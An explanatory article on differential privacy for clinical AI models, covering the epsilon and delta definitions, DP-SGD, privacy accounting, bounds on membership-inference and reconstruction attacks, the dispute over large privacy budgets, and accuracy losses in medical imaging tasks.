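# Privacy versus accuracy in differentially private clinical AI, and the debate over acceptable epsilon

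## Differential privacy and how it is added to model training

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical standard that limits how much the result of a computation can depend on any one person's data, and therefore how much anyone can learn about that data from the result. Cynthia Dwork and other computer scientists introduced it in 2006 for queries to statistical databases. Researchers later applied it to training AI models, where the result is the finished model. The privacy budget, written ε (epsilon), sets the strength of the limit, and a smaller ε means stronger protection.

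A diagnostic model trained on patient records can reveal information about those patients to people who merely use it. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) attacked models built on seven large clinical datasets and could tell, almost without error, whether certain patients' data had been used in training. DP provably limits such leaks by adding random noise during training, but the noise can make the diagnoses worse. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026) examined this effect across 74 studies in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*. A hospital therefore has to weigh the exposure of patients in the training data against wrong diagnoses among the patients the model later serves, who may be different people.

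### What a trained model can give away

A membership inference attack is an attempt to find out whether a person's data was used to train a model. Models tend to be slightly more confident about records they trained on than about new ones, so an attacker submits the person's record and checks whether the model's confidence is unusually high. The attacker must already know something about the person, as *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) points out, and learns only whether the person's data was used. How much that matters depends on who else is in the training data. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts from routine blood tests whether cancer immunotherapy will work. Everyone whose record helped train that model has cancer, so confirming that a person's record was used reveals their diagnosis.

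A reconstruction attack is an attempt to recover training data, such as a scan, from a model or from the updates computers exchange during training. Researchers have extracted full training records from large language models and image generators. What an attacker can achieve depends on the threat model, meaning the assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do. Someone who types queries into a hospital's web page has less information than someone who can see the model's parameters or observe its training.

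Hospitals usually remove names and record numbers before they share data. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, explain that this is not enough because a few ordinary facts in rich data can identify a person as well as a name can. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, recalls the best-known demonstration, in which the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that ZIP code, birth date and sex together identified 87.1% of respondents to the 1990 US census. She also found the Massachusetts governor's record in a release of supposedly anonymous health data. Missing names hinder an attacker even less with a trained model, because the attacker already has a named person's record and only needs to learn whether the model was trained on it. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) describes this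 risk for a model that analyses tissue slides. Its developers had removed the explicit identifiers, but revealing that someone was in a cohort of cancer patients would still disclose the illness.

Publishing only totals does not help much either. Dwork and Roth imagine querying a medical database for the number of people who carry the sickle cell trait, and then for the number of carriers not named X. Each answer covers a large group, but subtracting the second from the first reveals whether Mr. X carries the trait.

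In federated learning, hospitals keep their data and send model updates to a central server. The updates are computed from patient data, and Mohammadi and colleagues warn that they can leak it to anyone who inspects them. The finished model is also open to the same attacks as any other, which is why Knolle and colleagues write that federated learning does not protect against the kind of membership inference they ran. Federated learning may still be worth using, but it sets no numerical limit on what an attacker can learn, whether by known methods or by ones not yet invented.

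### The definition

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains a certain person's data and the other does not. Such datasets are called neighbouring datasets. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, for instance a training run that takes in a dataset and puts out a model. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

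Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

In words, adding or removing one person's data can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ (delta). The condition holds in both directions, so it also limits how much less likely an outcome can become. The probabilities come entirely from the noise inside M. The formula does not depend on how typical the patient is or what the attacker knows.

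At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the output cannot depend on the data at all, so it is perfectly private but useless. For small values, e^ε is close to 1 + ε, so ε = 0.1 permits a change in probability of about a tenth. The permitted factor grows exponentially, reaching about 2.7 at ε = 1, 2,981 at ε = 8 and 485 million at ε = 20. Suppose an output has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing when a patient's data is absent. Ignoring δ, including the patient's data can raise that chance to about 2.7 in a million at ε = 1 and 3 in a thousand at ε = 8. At ε = 20, the formula allows the output to become certain. These are worst-case limits, and researchers dispute how much protection remains in practice when ε is large.

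Delta is the small probability with which the ε bound is allowed to fail. A lecture from OpenDP, a project that develops open-source software for differential privacy, shows the danger of setting it too high with a procedure that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's whole record. Each person's data affects the output with probability only 1/n, so the procedure satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, though it exposes somebody every time. Delta should therefore be far below 1/n, which for a hospital with 50,000 patients means far below 0.00002. Failures are less severe with the Gaussian noise that developers use in model training. *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide from Google (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), explains that when the ε bound fails under such noise, a somewhat looser bound still holds.

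The definition also deliberately excludes some harms that a study can cause. Dwork and Roth give the example of a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premium may go up as a result, but the study would have reached the same finding without that smoker's record. DP treats the finding as knowledge about a population and protects only against the consequences of the individual's own participation.

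### Randomized response: two coin flips

Randomized response is the simplest procedure that meets the definition of differential privacy. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965, four decades before that definition existed, as a way to ask people embarrassing questions. Ligett (2016), in *Intro to Differential Privacy, Properties, Randomized Response*, describes a version with two coins. A patient asked whether she uses illegal drugs flips a coin in secret. If it lands tails, she answers truthfully. If it lands heads, she flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

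A patient who uses drugs says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A patient who does not use drugs says "yes" only when both coins land heads, which has probability 1/4, so a "yes" does not prove drug use. The two probabilities differ by a factor of 3, as do the probabilities of "no", so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, with δ = 0.

The clinic can still estimate the overall rate. If a share p of patients use drugs, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. When 350 out of 1,000 patients say "yes", the estimate is p = 2 × (0.35 − 0.25) = 20%. The coin flips make this estimate less certain. Its standard error is about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if patients answered directly and honestly, and the clinic would need nearly six times as many patients to match that precision. Even a survey with one question therefore trades accuracy for privacy, and a larger dataset is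 one way to make up for the lost accuracy.

Because ε bounds a ratio, its practical effect depends on the number of possible outputs. Cyffers extends randomized response to a question with 3,790 possible answers, the number of available emoji. With ε still at ln 3, the procedure returns a wrong answer 99.92% of the time. Returning the true answer 75% of the time, as the two coins do, requires an ε of about 9.3.

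### One image or one patient

The formula covers one person's data, but a developer has to decide what the software will treat as one item, called the unit of privacy. It may be a single image, a hospital visit, or everything a patient has contributed. Many training programs protect one example at a time by default, which in radiology means one image.

A per-image guarantee is much weaker for a patient with many images. If one image can multiply the probability of an outcome by e^ε, then k images can multiply it by e^(kε), so the patient's epsilon is kε. Delta grows even faster, to k · e^(kε) · δ. Ponomareva and colleagues calculate that, for a person with 20 examples, a per-example guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ becomes ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶.

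Twenty images per patient is realistic. The mammography data that Knolle and colleagues used contains 360,159 images from 19,429 women, an average of between 18 and 19 each. Training on it with ε = 1 per image would guarantee an average participant only about ε = 19. This conversion assumes the worst case, in which all of a woman's images push the model the same way, and actual leakage may be far smaller. But when Knolle and colleagues trained with ε = 1 per record, attacks on some patients succeeded more often than the per-record guarantee would permit, and they conclude that full protection requires a per-patient guarantee.

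*Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) gives another reason for the same choice. Training on a patient's past records also shifted the model's predictions on that patient's later records, even where the patient's health had since changed. The model had therefore learned information specific to the patient as much as to any one image.

Definitions of "neighbouring" datasets also differ. Some add or remove one item, as above, and others replace one item with another. Replacement is a removal plus an addition, so a given ε provides a roughly twice as strong guarantee under that rule. Two published values of ε are comparable only if they use the same unit and the same rule.

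### One step of private training

Training a neural network repeatedly adjusts its many numerical values, called parameters, to reduce its errors. The standard way to train a model privately is now DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which controls each example's influence at every step. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) presented it in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. They chose it over adding noise to the parameters after ordinary training because nobody has a useful bound on how far one example can move the final parameters, and enough noise to cover the worst case would ruin the model. When the unit of privacy is one record, each step works as follows.

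1. The program draws a random batch of about L records out of N. For each record xᵢ it computes a separate gradient gᵢ, a list of numbers that shows how the error on that record would change with each parameter.
2. It clips every gradient to a maximum length C: ḡᵢ = gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖). With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, and a gradient of length 0.6 stays as it is.
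3. It adds up the clipped gradients and divides by L, which gives the average direction for the batch.
4. It adds Gaussian noise. The noise has standard deviation σC on each coordinate of the sum, or σC/L on the average, so the noisy gradient is g̃ = (1/L) · (Σ ḡᵢ + N(0, σ²C²I)). The number σ is the noise multiplier.
5. It moves the parameters a small distance against the noisy gradient: θ ← θ − ηg̃, where η is the learning rate.

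Clipping and noise depend on each other. After clipping, one record can change the sum by at most C, however unusual the record is. Noise with standard deviation σC then hides a change of that size. If σ = 1, the noise in any direction is typically as large as the most a single patient's record could contribute. A pattern shared by 1,000 records can add up to 1,000C and so stand out clearly above the noise.

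Real training is harder than that comparison suggests because noise is added to every parameter. In a network with 1.5 million parameters, noise with σ = 1 has a total length of about 1,225C, which exceeds the largest possible sum of clipped gradients from a batch of 1,000 records. Although much of this noise points in directions that do not matter for the task, and some of it cancels over thousands of steps, its size helps explain why private training works better with large batches and worse on small datasets. Clipping also reduces accuracy because it shortens the largest gradients most, and those tend to come from records that the model still gets wrong.

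DP-SGD takes more memory and time than ordinary training because it needs a gradient for each record, not just one for the whole batch. Developers also have to avoid batch normalization, a common component that rescales each image using statistics from the others in its batch. Mohammadi and colleagues report that it interferes with per-record gradients and that medical studies most often replace it with group normalization, which treats each image separately. For a patient-level guarantee, the program has to clip the combined contribution of each patient's records.

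### Adding up the budget

Every training step uses patient data and therefore some of the privacy budget. Composition rules give the total used. Under basic composition, two procedures with guarantees (ε₁, δ₁) and (ε₂, δ₂) on the same data together satisfy (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂). Over thousands of steps, this simple addition gives a total too large to be useful.

A privacy accountant is a program that can compute a tighter total by using the random batches and the fresh noise at each step. A record that enters 1% of the batches has no influence on most steps. The privacy loss for a particular output is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under D to its probability under D′. Some outputs make the patient's presence look more likely and others less, so the losses from separate steps partly offset one another, and the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

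The moments accountant of Abadi and colleagues bounds α(λ) = ln E[e^(λc)] for a range of values λ, which summarizes how widely the privacy loss c can spread. These bounds add from step to step. At the end of training, for any chosen ε, the accountant computes δ as the smallest value of e^(α(λ) − λε) over λ. In their example, with batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps (about 100 passes through the data), the best earlier composition theorem gives ε ≈ 9.34 and the moments accountant gives ε ≈ 1.26.

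Both calculations describe the same training run, with the same noise and the same resulting model, but one proves a tighter bound. A published ε is therefore a proven upper bound on privacy loss, and a looser accountant can make an identical model look several times less private. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) surveys newer accountants. Most medical studies now use one based on Rényi differential privacy, a related definition that gives a tighter bound when the privacy losses from many training steps are added together.

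According to *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022), the accountant for DP-SGD calculates ε from δ, the noise multiplier, the share of the data in each batch and the number of steps. The clipping length C does not affect ε because the noise scales with C. Developers commonly choose ε first, then solve for the noise that will keep the whole run within it.

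Under composition, privacy loss also adds up across training runs. If a hospital releases a pneumonia model with ε = 3 and a heart failure model with ε = 5, both trained on the same patients, the two releases together guarantee those patients ε = 8. If the models are trained on groups with no patient in common, nobody's total exceeds 5. Trial runs to choose settings such as the learning rate also use the data, and Ponomareva and colleagues insist that developers account for them. Older methods have no comparable way to add up privacy loss. Cyffers cites k-anonymity, which makes each record look the same as at least k − 1 others, but two releases that each satisfy it can together identify a single person.

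Post-processing the output of a differentially private procedure keeps the same ε and δ, as long as it does not use the original data again. DP-SGD relies on this property because the parameter update in its last step uses only the noisy gradient. The property also covers anything an attacker computes from the trained model. The bound holds even against the adversary Abadi and colleagues assume, who knows the training method, has the model's parameters and may control every training record except the one under attack.

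A hospital can therefore use a privately trained model to diagnose any number of new patients without using more of the privacy budget. Mohammadi and colleagues add that this changes if a system consults the raw records to answer each query, or if the model keeps learning after deployment. Each new access to the records then uses more of the budget, and the hospital has to keep tracking the total with a privacy accountant.

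## What the mathematics guarantees at each epsilon

The definition of differential privacy compares two training runs, one with a patient's record and one without it. Patients and hospitals usually want to know how sure an outsider could become that the patient was in the data. Bayes' rule converts the definition's guarantee into a limit on that certainty.

### From prior odds to posterior odds

Suppose an attacker believes, before seeing the model, that a patient's record was in the training data with probability p. The odds are p/(1 − p), so a 1% suspicion means odds of 1 to 99. After seeing the model o, the attacker's odds become

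Pr(in | o) / Pr(out | o) = [Pr(o | in) / Pr(o | out)] × p/(1 − p).

"In" and "out" describe neighbouring datasets, so differential privacy limits the ratio in square brackets. If we ignore δ, the ratio is at most e^ε, so the posterior odds are at most e^ε times the prior odds. The highest probability the attacker can justify is therefore e^ε p / (1 − p + e^ε p).

| ε | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% | Starting from 0.01% |
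|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 0.011% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% | 0.027% |
| 3 | 95% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% | 23% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

An observer's initial probability matters as much as ε. A neighbour who knows only that someone lives in the hospital's catchment area may start far below 1%, while a colleague who knows that the person had cancer treatment there during the study years may start near 50%. At ε = 3, the colleague can become almost certain, but the neighbour stays far from certain. At ε = 20, the formula allows both to become almost certain.

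### False positives and false negatives

The same guarantee has a form that needs no prior belief. Let α be the chance that an attacker's test wrongly flags a patient whose record was absent (a false positive), and β the chance that it misses a patient whose record was present (a false negative). Applying the definition to the events "flagged" and "not flagged" gives

1 − β ≤ e^ε α + δ and 1 − α ≤ e^ε β + δ.

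An attacker who accepts a 1% false positive rate can detect a member with probability at most 2.7% at ε = 1, 20% at ε = 3, and 99.97% at ε = 8. If the attacker's false positive and false negative rates are equal, each must be at least 1/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 1 that is 27%, or 100% minus the 73% in the table.

A single pair (ε, δ) describes a training procedure only roughly, however. A fuller description is the trade-off curve f, where f(α) is the lowest false negative rate that any test can reach at false positive rate α. Researchers call a guarantee stated this way f-differential privacy. For Gaussian noise the curve has a simple formula, which Kaissis, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy*, use:

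f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ).

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and μ is the largest change one record can cause, divided by the standard deviation of the noise.

A single release with μ = 1 has an ε of about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Based on that ε alone, an attacker starting at 50% might be right 98.8% of the time, but the curve shows that the best possible accuracy is 69%. For Gaussian noise at the same δ, the best possible accuracy is about 55% at ε = 1, 64% at ε = 3, 80% at ε = 8 and 96% at ε = 20.

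The gap arises because ε has to cover rare, unusually revealing outputs, whereas an attacker's accuracy is averaged over all outputs. In the example with μ = 1, an attacker who targets a true member becomes at least 95% certain in fewer than one release in a hundred. The average is a fair summary for a hospital that plans many releases, but it is less reassuring for a patient whose data is in an unusually revealing one.

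Both calculations assume the best attacker that probability theory allows. *Generalised Likelihood Ratio Testing Adversaries through the Differential Privacy Lens* (2022) reports an effective guarantee of ε = 0.95 against that attacker and ε = 0.37 against a slightly weaker one, with the same noise and δ = 10⁻⁴.

### Why reconstruction is harder than membership inference

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) point out in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* that an attacker who can accurately reconstruct a training record can also infer membership, by comparing the reconstruction with two candidates to tell which one the developer used. Noise that defeats membership inference therefore defeats reconstruction too. Less noise may be enough if reconstruction is the only worry, because a reconstruction attack has to pick the right record out of all the possibilities, while membership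 inference only has to settle a yes-or-no question.

How much less depends on κ (kappa), the attacker's chance of producing an acceptable reconstruction without seeing the model at all. If the target record was never in the training data, the model holds no information about it, and any guess succeeds with probability at most κ. Adding the record can multiply that probability by at most e^ε, plus δ. So

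chance of reconstruction ≤ κ · e^ε + δ.

*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) gives the example of an attacker trying to read a four-digit number plate in a photograph of a car. If all 10,000 plates are equally likely, the attacker's chance of guessing correctly without the model, κ, is 0.0001. The upper limit on the attacker's chance of success, κe^ε, is then 0.2% at ε = 3 and 30% at ε = 8, and it reaches 100% at about ε = 9.2. For membership inference from a 50% prior, κe^ε reaches 100% at about ε = 0.7, though the odds formula still gives a useful limit above that.

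The published bounds differ mainly in what they let the attacker know.

Balle and colleagues assume an "informed adversary" who has every training record except the target, the training algorithm and the finished model's parameters. They represent what this attacker already believes about the missing record as a probability distribution. The analyst must also decide how close a reconstruction has to be to count as a success, which they call a policy question. If the attacker knows only that the record is a vector of d numbers with length at most 1, then κ, the chance of succeeding by luck, shrinks exponentially as d grows. For a 28 × 28 image, d is 784 and the chance of guessing within half a unit of the record is 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, so even ε = 500 keeps the limit on the attacker's chance of success below one in a billion billion. In general, that chance becomes negligible as d grows, provided ε grows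 more slowly than d.

They also prove the reverse, that a procedure must satisfy differential privacy if it resists exact reconstruction by attackers who have already narrowed the record down to any two candidates. Large privacy budgets can stop reconstruction only because the attacker is uncertain about a great deal.

Hayes and colleagues consider an attacker who sees more of the training, including every noisy gradient. The attacker also knows all the other records and has a shortlist of n candidates that includes the true one. They calculate a bound on the attacker's success directly from the noise and sampling in DP-SGD rather than from ε. They matched this bound with an attack that subtracts the known gradients, measures how closely each candidate's gradient aligns with the remainder, and picks the best fit.

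With ten candidates, a blind guess succeeds 10% of the time. At ε = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 100 steps, the upper bound on the attack's success rate was about 20% when each step sampled 1% of the data and about 35% when it sampled 99%. The attack itself succeeded about 15% and 32% of the time, respectively. The simple product κ · e^ε exceeds 1 in this case, so as a bound it guarantees nothing. Two training runs with the same published ε can therefore carry different reconstruction risks.

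Kaissis and colleagues assume the same attacker, who has a shortlist of candidate records, but replace the repeated random sampling in that calculation with a direct formula. The attacker's probability of success is at most 1 − f(κ), because checking whether the guess matches the record is itself a membership test with false positive rate κ. With μ = 1 and ten candidates (κ = 0.1), the limit is 38.9%.

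Several of the same researchers then dropped the assumption that the attacker has a shortlist. In *Bounding Reconstruction Attack Success of Adversaries Without Data Priors*, Ziller, Riess and colleagues (2024) argue that someone who already has the target image would have no reason to reconstruct it. Their attacker knows nothing about the images except their size, but can choose the model's architecture and loss function, as a malicious server in federated learning might. The attacker swaps in a model whose gradient is a copy of the input image, which gives a perfect reconstruction without differential privacy. DP-SGD clips this copy and adds noise, so its expected correlation with the original is at most 1/√(1 + Nσ²), where N is the number of pixel values and σ is the noise multiplier.

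For σ = 1, that correlation is at most 3.2% for an image with 1,000 values and 0.3% for one with 100,000. The attacker with ten candidates succeeds up to 38.9% of the time, regardless of image size. Both limits rise as more steps use the same record. With 1,000 values, they reach 10% correlation and 97% success after ten steps, and the correlation limit reaches 99.5% after 100,000 steps. These figures assume that every step uses the record and that the noise per step is fixed, so ε rises with the number of steps.

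### How far the emoji example carries over to images

Cyffers makes the same argument with an emoji example. With K possible answers, randomized response returns the true one with probability e^ε/(K − 1 + e^ε), so a 75% chance of a true answer requires ε = ln 3 for two options but about 9.33 for 3,790. Cyffers uses this to argue that intuition from simple cases usually overstates the danger in complicated ones. When all K options are equally likely, a bound that Balle and colleagues cite for finite sets of records reduces to the same expression, so no procedure with that ε and δ = 0 could reveal the emoji more often.

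When the emoji formula is applied to images, K should count only the plausible ones. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values with 256 levels each. If K counts every combination of those values, an attacker would need ε above 17,000 to recover the picture exactly three times in four. But nearly all of those combinations look like static, and anyone who has seen a chest X-ray can discard them.

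How far an attacker can narrow down the possible images is partly an empirical question. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (2022) notes that real attackers can exploit the smoothness of natural images, which its bounds leave out. *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* (2025) models this kind of knowledge as a smaller set of "feasible" images, all equally likely. The attack in *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (2024) uses an image generator to clean up the noisy copy that Ziller's attacker obtains. The generator always produces realistic pictures, so its output is closer to the original. Even so, a bound that assumes the attacker has a shortlist of 256 images including the target greatly overestimated this attack's success. Realistic risk therefore lies somewhere between that bound and the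 figures that assume no prior knowledge, and those figures don't guarantee protection against an attacker with a good image generator.

Experiments suggest that an image's size gives it considerable protection against reconstruction when the attacker has no shortlist of candidates. Hayes and colleagues gave such an attacker every gradient and all the other training records. The attack began to work well on handwritten digits only at ε between 100 and 1,000, and on small colour photographs only between 1,000 and 10,000.

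The emoji argument fails when the attacker's question has few possible answers. An attacker choosing from a shortlist of ten scans could reach 75% success at ε = 3.3. Whether a scan showed a tumour, or whether a patient belonged to a cancer cohort, has only two possible answers, and at ε = 9.33 an attacker who starts from even odds could be 99.99% sure. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) covers these cases with a single bound that depends on the attacker only through the chance of success beforehand. That chance is one half for guessing membership and lowest for reconstructing a whole record, with guessing one attribute from the others in between. A large ε may therefore be defensible for preventing scans from being reconstructed, even though it guarantees little protection against revealing who was in the study.

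### Choosing the noise for a stated risk

European guidance on releasing clinical data speaks of re-identification and inference, and has no use for ε as such. A hospital would like to start from a tolerable risk and work back to the noise. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, make this possible with one inequality for all three threats:

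chance of success ≤ 1 − f(baseline).

The baseline, like κ above, is the attacker's chance of success without the release. The attacker again knows every record but one and has some prior belief about the last. Only the definition of success differs between threats. It can mean singling out the person, inferring an attribute such as HIV status, or reconstructing the record. Earlier work used separate formulas for these threats, some with different assumptions about the attacker, which made the results hard to compare.

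To choose the noise level, a developer first sets the largest acceptable rise in the attacker's chance of success. Privacy software then computes the curve f for different noise levels, and the developer picks the lowest one that stays within the limit. If people can't agree on a baseline, the developer can use the largest rise over all baselines. This equals the δ that privacy accounting software computes at ε = 0, so existing tools can produce it.

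The gain in precision can be large. For the state-level data from the 2020 US census (ε = 10.6, δ = 10⁻¹⁰), the standard conversion from ε puts the upper limit on the rise in an attacker's success at more than 99 percentage points. An analysis based on Rényi differential privacy lowers that limit to 73 points, and the method of Kulynych and colleagues lowers it to 52. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of short texts, with the worst-case rise limited to 15 points. Their calculation needed about 20% less noise than the Rényi one to meet that limit, and accuracy rose from 52%, hardly better than guessing, to 70%.

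Kulynych works at Lausanne University Hospital, where the method has obvious uses. In *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data* (2026), an interview for SYNTHIA, a European project on synthetic health data, he and Jean Louis Raisaro describe a setting with Gaussian noise where the apparent risk fell from 99% to 26%.

Even with a better conversion, a large ε can still be unsafe. For a single release with Gaussian noise at δ = 10⁻⁵, a worst-case rise of 15 points corresponds to an ε of about 1.5, and at ε = 8 the worst-case rise is about 60 points. To justify an ε near 10, developers have to argue that the relevant attacker starts from a low baseline. The choice of baseline is open to abuse, and Kulynych and colleagues warn of "privacy theater" if an organisation picks one that is too low.

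They report that, for a disease affecting 1 person in 10,000, the census release adds almost nothing to an attacker's success. But an attacker who always answers "no" is already right 99.99% of the time, so the average success rate across everyone can hardly rise, even if the release badly exposes the few people who have the disease.

### The dispute over large budgets

A group of privacy researchers at Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Catalonia has argued for years that large privacy budgets make the guarantee meaningless. In *The Limits of Differential Privacy*, Domingo-Ferrer, Sánchez and Blanco-Justicia (2020) argue that a meaningful guarantee needs ε of at most 1, and that developers raise ε because the results are otherwise poor. They quote Frank McSherry, a co-inventor of differential privacy, as calling values as high as 14 pointless. They also object to setting δ close to 1/n, which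 the definition's creators consider dangerous.

Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues (2022) explain ε using randomized response in *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy*. With two possible answers, ε = 8 corresponds to telling the truth 99.97% of the time, which gives respondents almost no protection. They conclude that private training at such values means adding noise and hoping it protects privacy, and that developers should test the trained model with attacks.

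In their own tests on a set of small photographs, ordinary training gave 67% accuracy and an attacker's advantage (true positive rate minus false positive rate) of 0.64. Dropout and L2 regularization, two standard remedies for overfitting, cut the advantage to 0.10 and raised accuracy to 72%. DP-SGD reduced the advantage by a similar amount, but even at the weakest privacy budgets it was less accurate than training with moderate use of those remedies.

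The arithmetic is right, and it applies fully to membership in a disease cohort. It does not settle the question for reconstruction, where two-answer randomized response is the wrong comparison. It is also incomplete for Gaussian noise, which at ε = 8 limits the average attacker to about 80% accuracy. Part of the criticism also rests on a loose formula. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues cite a limit of e^ε − 1 on the attacker's advantage, but this exceeds 1 above ε = 0.7 and so no longer constrains the attacker. The two error inequalities give a tighter limit of (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), or 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.91 at ε = 3. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues acknowledge that an attack measures only a lower bound on leakage. Dropout did well against the attacks they ran, but its performance against a better attack is unknown.

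In the newest version of the critique, *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025) argue that only ε = 0 hides a person perfectly and that any positive budget needs testing after the fact. The second claim goes too far, because the mathematics alone guarantees that at ε = 1 a 1% suspicion cannot rise above 2.7%. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez prefer k-anonymity, which promises that nobody can link a record to its owner with probability above 1/k, a limit that is easy to interpret at any setting. They recommend a version that states this limit directly, since the usual version, which only requires groups of k matching records, can sometimes be undone.

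The proposal is a poor fit for clinical AI. It concerns publishing records, and releasing a trained model does not publish any. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez themselves observe that membership inference is often the only plausible attack on a model that outsiders can only query. They say protecting membership is often unnecessary, but they make an exception for datasets in which everyone has the same illness, and many medical datasets fit that description. They also concede that k-anonymity is weak under repeated releases, which no other privacy model handles better than differential privacy.

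Cyffers responds to this criticism by arguing that privacy risk is hard to estimate under any method, not just differential privacy, because the harm depends on who receives the information, whom it is about, and the terms on which it is shared. People are also poor judges of probability. Cyffers argues that few patients could say how accurate a diagnostic model should be, but nobody treats that as a reason to stop measuring accuracy.

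On this view, the order of magnitude of ε and what the budget covers matter much more than the exact value. In federated learning, for example, if n hospitals each add noise that gives a local guarantee of ε, the combined update has a guarantee of roughly ε/√n against people who see only the total. With 100 hospitals, the same noise can be reported as ε = 10 or ε = 1, depending on whether the hospitals trust the server. Developers can also report a smaller ε by protecting only the diagnosis and treating the rest of the record as public, or by counting each day's budget separately, as Apple did. Reporting a large ε that covers everything may be more honest.

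Cyffers also wants proponents of rival methods to meet the same standard by showing that protection survives further processing of the output and that privacy losses from repeated releases add up in a known way. Cyffers complains that the burden is currently on researchers to break each new method, and that a successful attack does not always end its promotion. Privacy claims for InstaHide, a scheme that disguises training images by mixing them together, continued after other researchers showed they could recover the images.

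The two sides are closer on practice than their titles suggest. Cyffers says that when a model's task is to predict the information that should stay private, differential privacy cannot remove the risk and using it amounts to privacy-washing. When the methods only need refining, developers may use a large privacy budget "without claiming full privacy guarantees", in the hope that later analysis will prove a smaller one. The critics object most to developers who do claim such guarantees. The two sides still disagree about whether noise with a weak guarantee is worth the lost accuracy when other methods stop the attacks known today with less loss. Cyffers values a limit that covers future attacks, even if it is loose. At ε = 8 or above, that limit is useful mainly against reconstruction.

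For the census data, converting from a single (ε, δ) pair turned a worst-case rise of 52 points into one of more than 99. This makes it harder to accept Cyffers's advice to use precise accounting internally and then publish only such a pair, on the ground that a slightly loose conversion does little harm when only the order of magnitude matters. A hospital that publishes the noise multiplier, the sampling rate and the number of steps alongside ε lets others compute the whole curve, without losing any accuracy.

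## How much accuracy medical models lose when trained privately

At ε = 1, differential privacy tightly limits what any attacker can learn about a patient, but the limit is much looser at ε = 8. Whether a hospital can accept the stricter setting depends on how many more diagnoses the model gets wrong. Researchers usually measure this by training a model with and without differential privacy and testing both versions on data not used in training.

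### What 74 studies found

Mohammadi and colleagues gathered these experiments in a scoping review, which maps a field without pooling its results into one estimate. In March 2025 they searched four databases for experiments that applied differentially private deep learning to a healthcare task. They included 51 of the 2,600 distinct records and found 23 more studies through citations and preprints. Most of the 74 studies used DP-SGD, and chest X-rays were the most common kind of data.

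They conclude that models trained with ε near 10 usually perform almost as well as those trained without differential privacy. With ε near 1, models often lose a lot of accuracy and sometimes fail to learn at all. Most results in their table are either accuracy, the share of correct answers, or AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so 50% is no better than guessing. On these two measures, the median loss is between 2 and 3 percentage points at ε from 5 to 10, and about 8 points at ε of 3 or less.

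Individual results vary widely. At ε = 1, a model for brain-wave and sensor data lost 0.6 points, while one for tabular records lost 28. The medians may understate the typical loss, because teams that cannot get private training to work have less to publish. Mohammadi and colleagues describe ε between 5 and 10 as strong protection, which is generous given how well the best attacker can do at ε = 8.

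The studies are hard to compare because few tested several values of ε on the same task, and many did not report δ, the privacy accountant, the clipping norm or the noise multiplier. Among studies that used methods other than DP-SGD, more than a third omitted ε, δ or the accountant. One study of tissue slides reached 81% accuracy at ε = 2.9 but only 78% at ε = 10, which suggests that chance or tuning affected its results more than the privacy budget did.

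### Chest X-rays, CT scans, speech and skin images

The loss at a given ε depends heavily on the task.

| Task | Measure | Non-private training | Looser budget | Stricter budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings on chest X-rays | AUC | 89.7% | 87.4% (ε = 7.9) | 84.0% (ε = 0.54) |
| Pancreatic cancer on abdominal CT | AUC | 99.7% | 99.3% (ε = 8) | 92.6% (ε = 0.54) |
| Disorders in recorded speech | Accuracy | 99.1% | 95% (ε = 7.5) | 88.3% (ε = 0.9) |
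| Dermoscopy (magnified skin images) | Accuracy | 69.1% | 61% (ε = 10) | 43% (ε = 3) |

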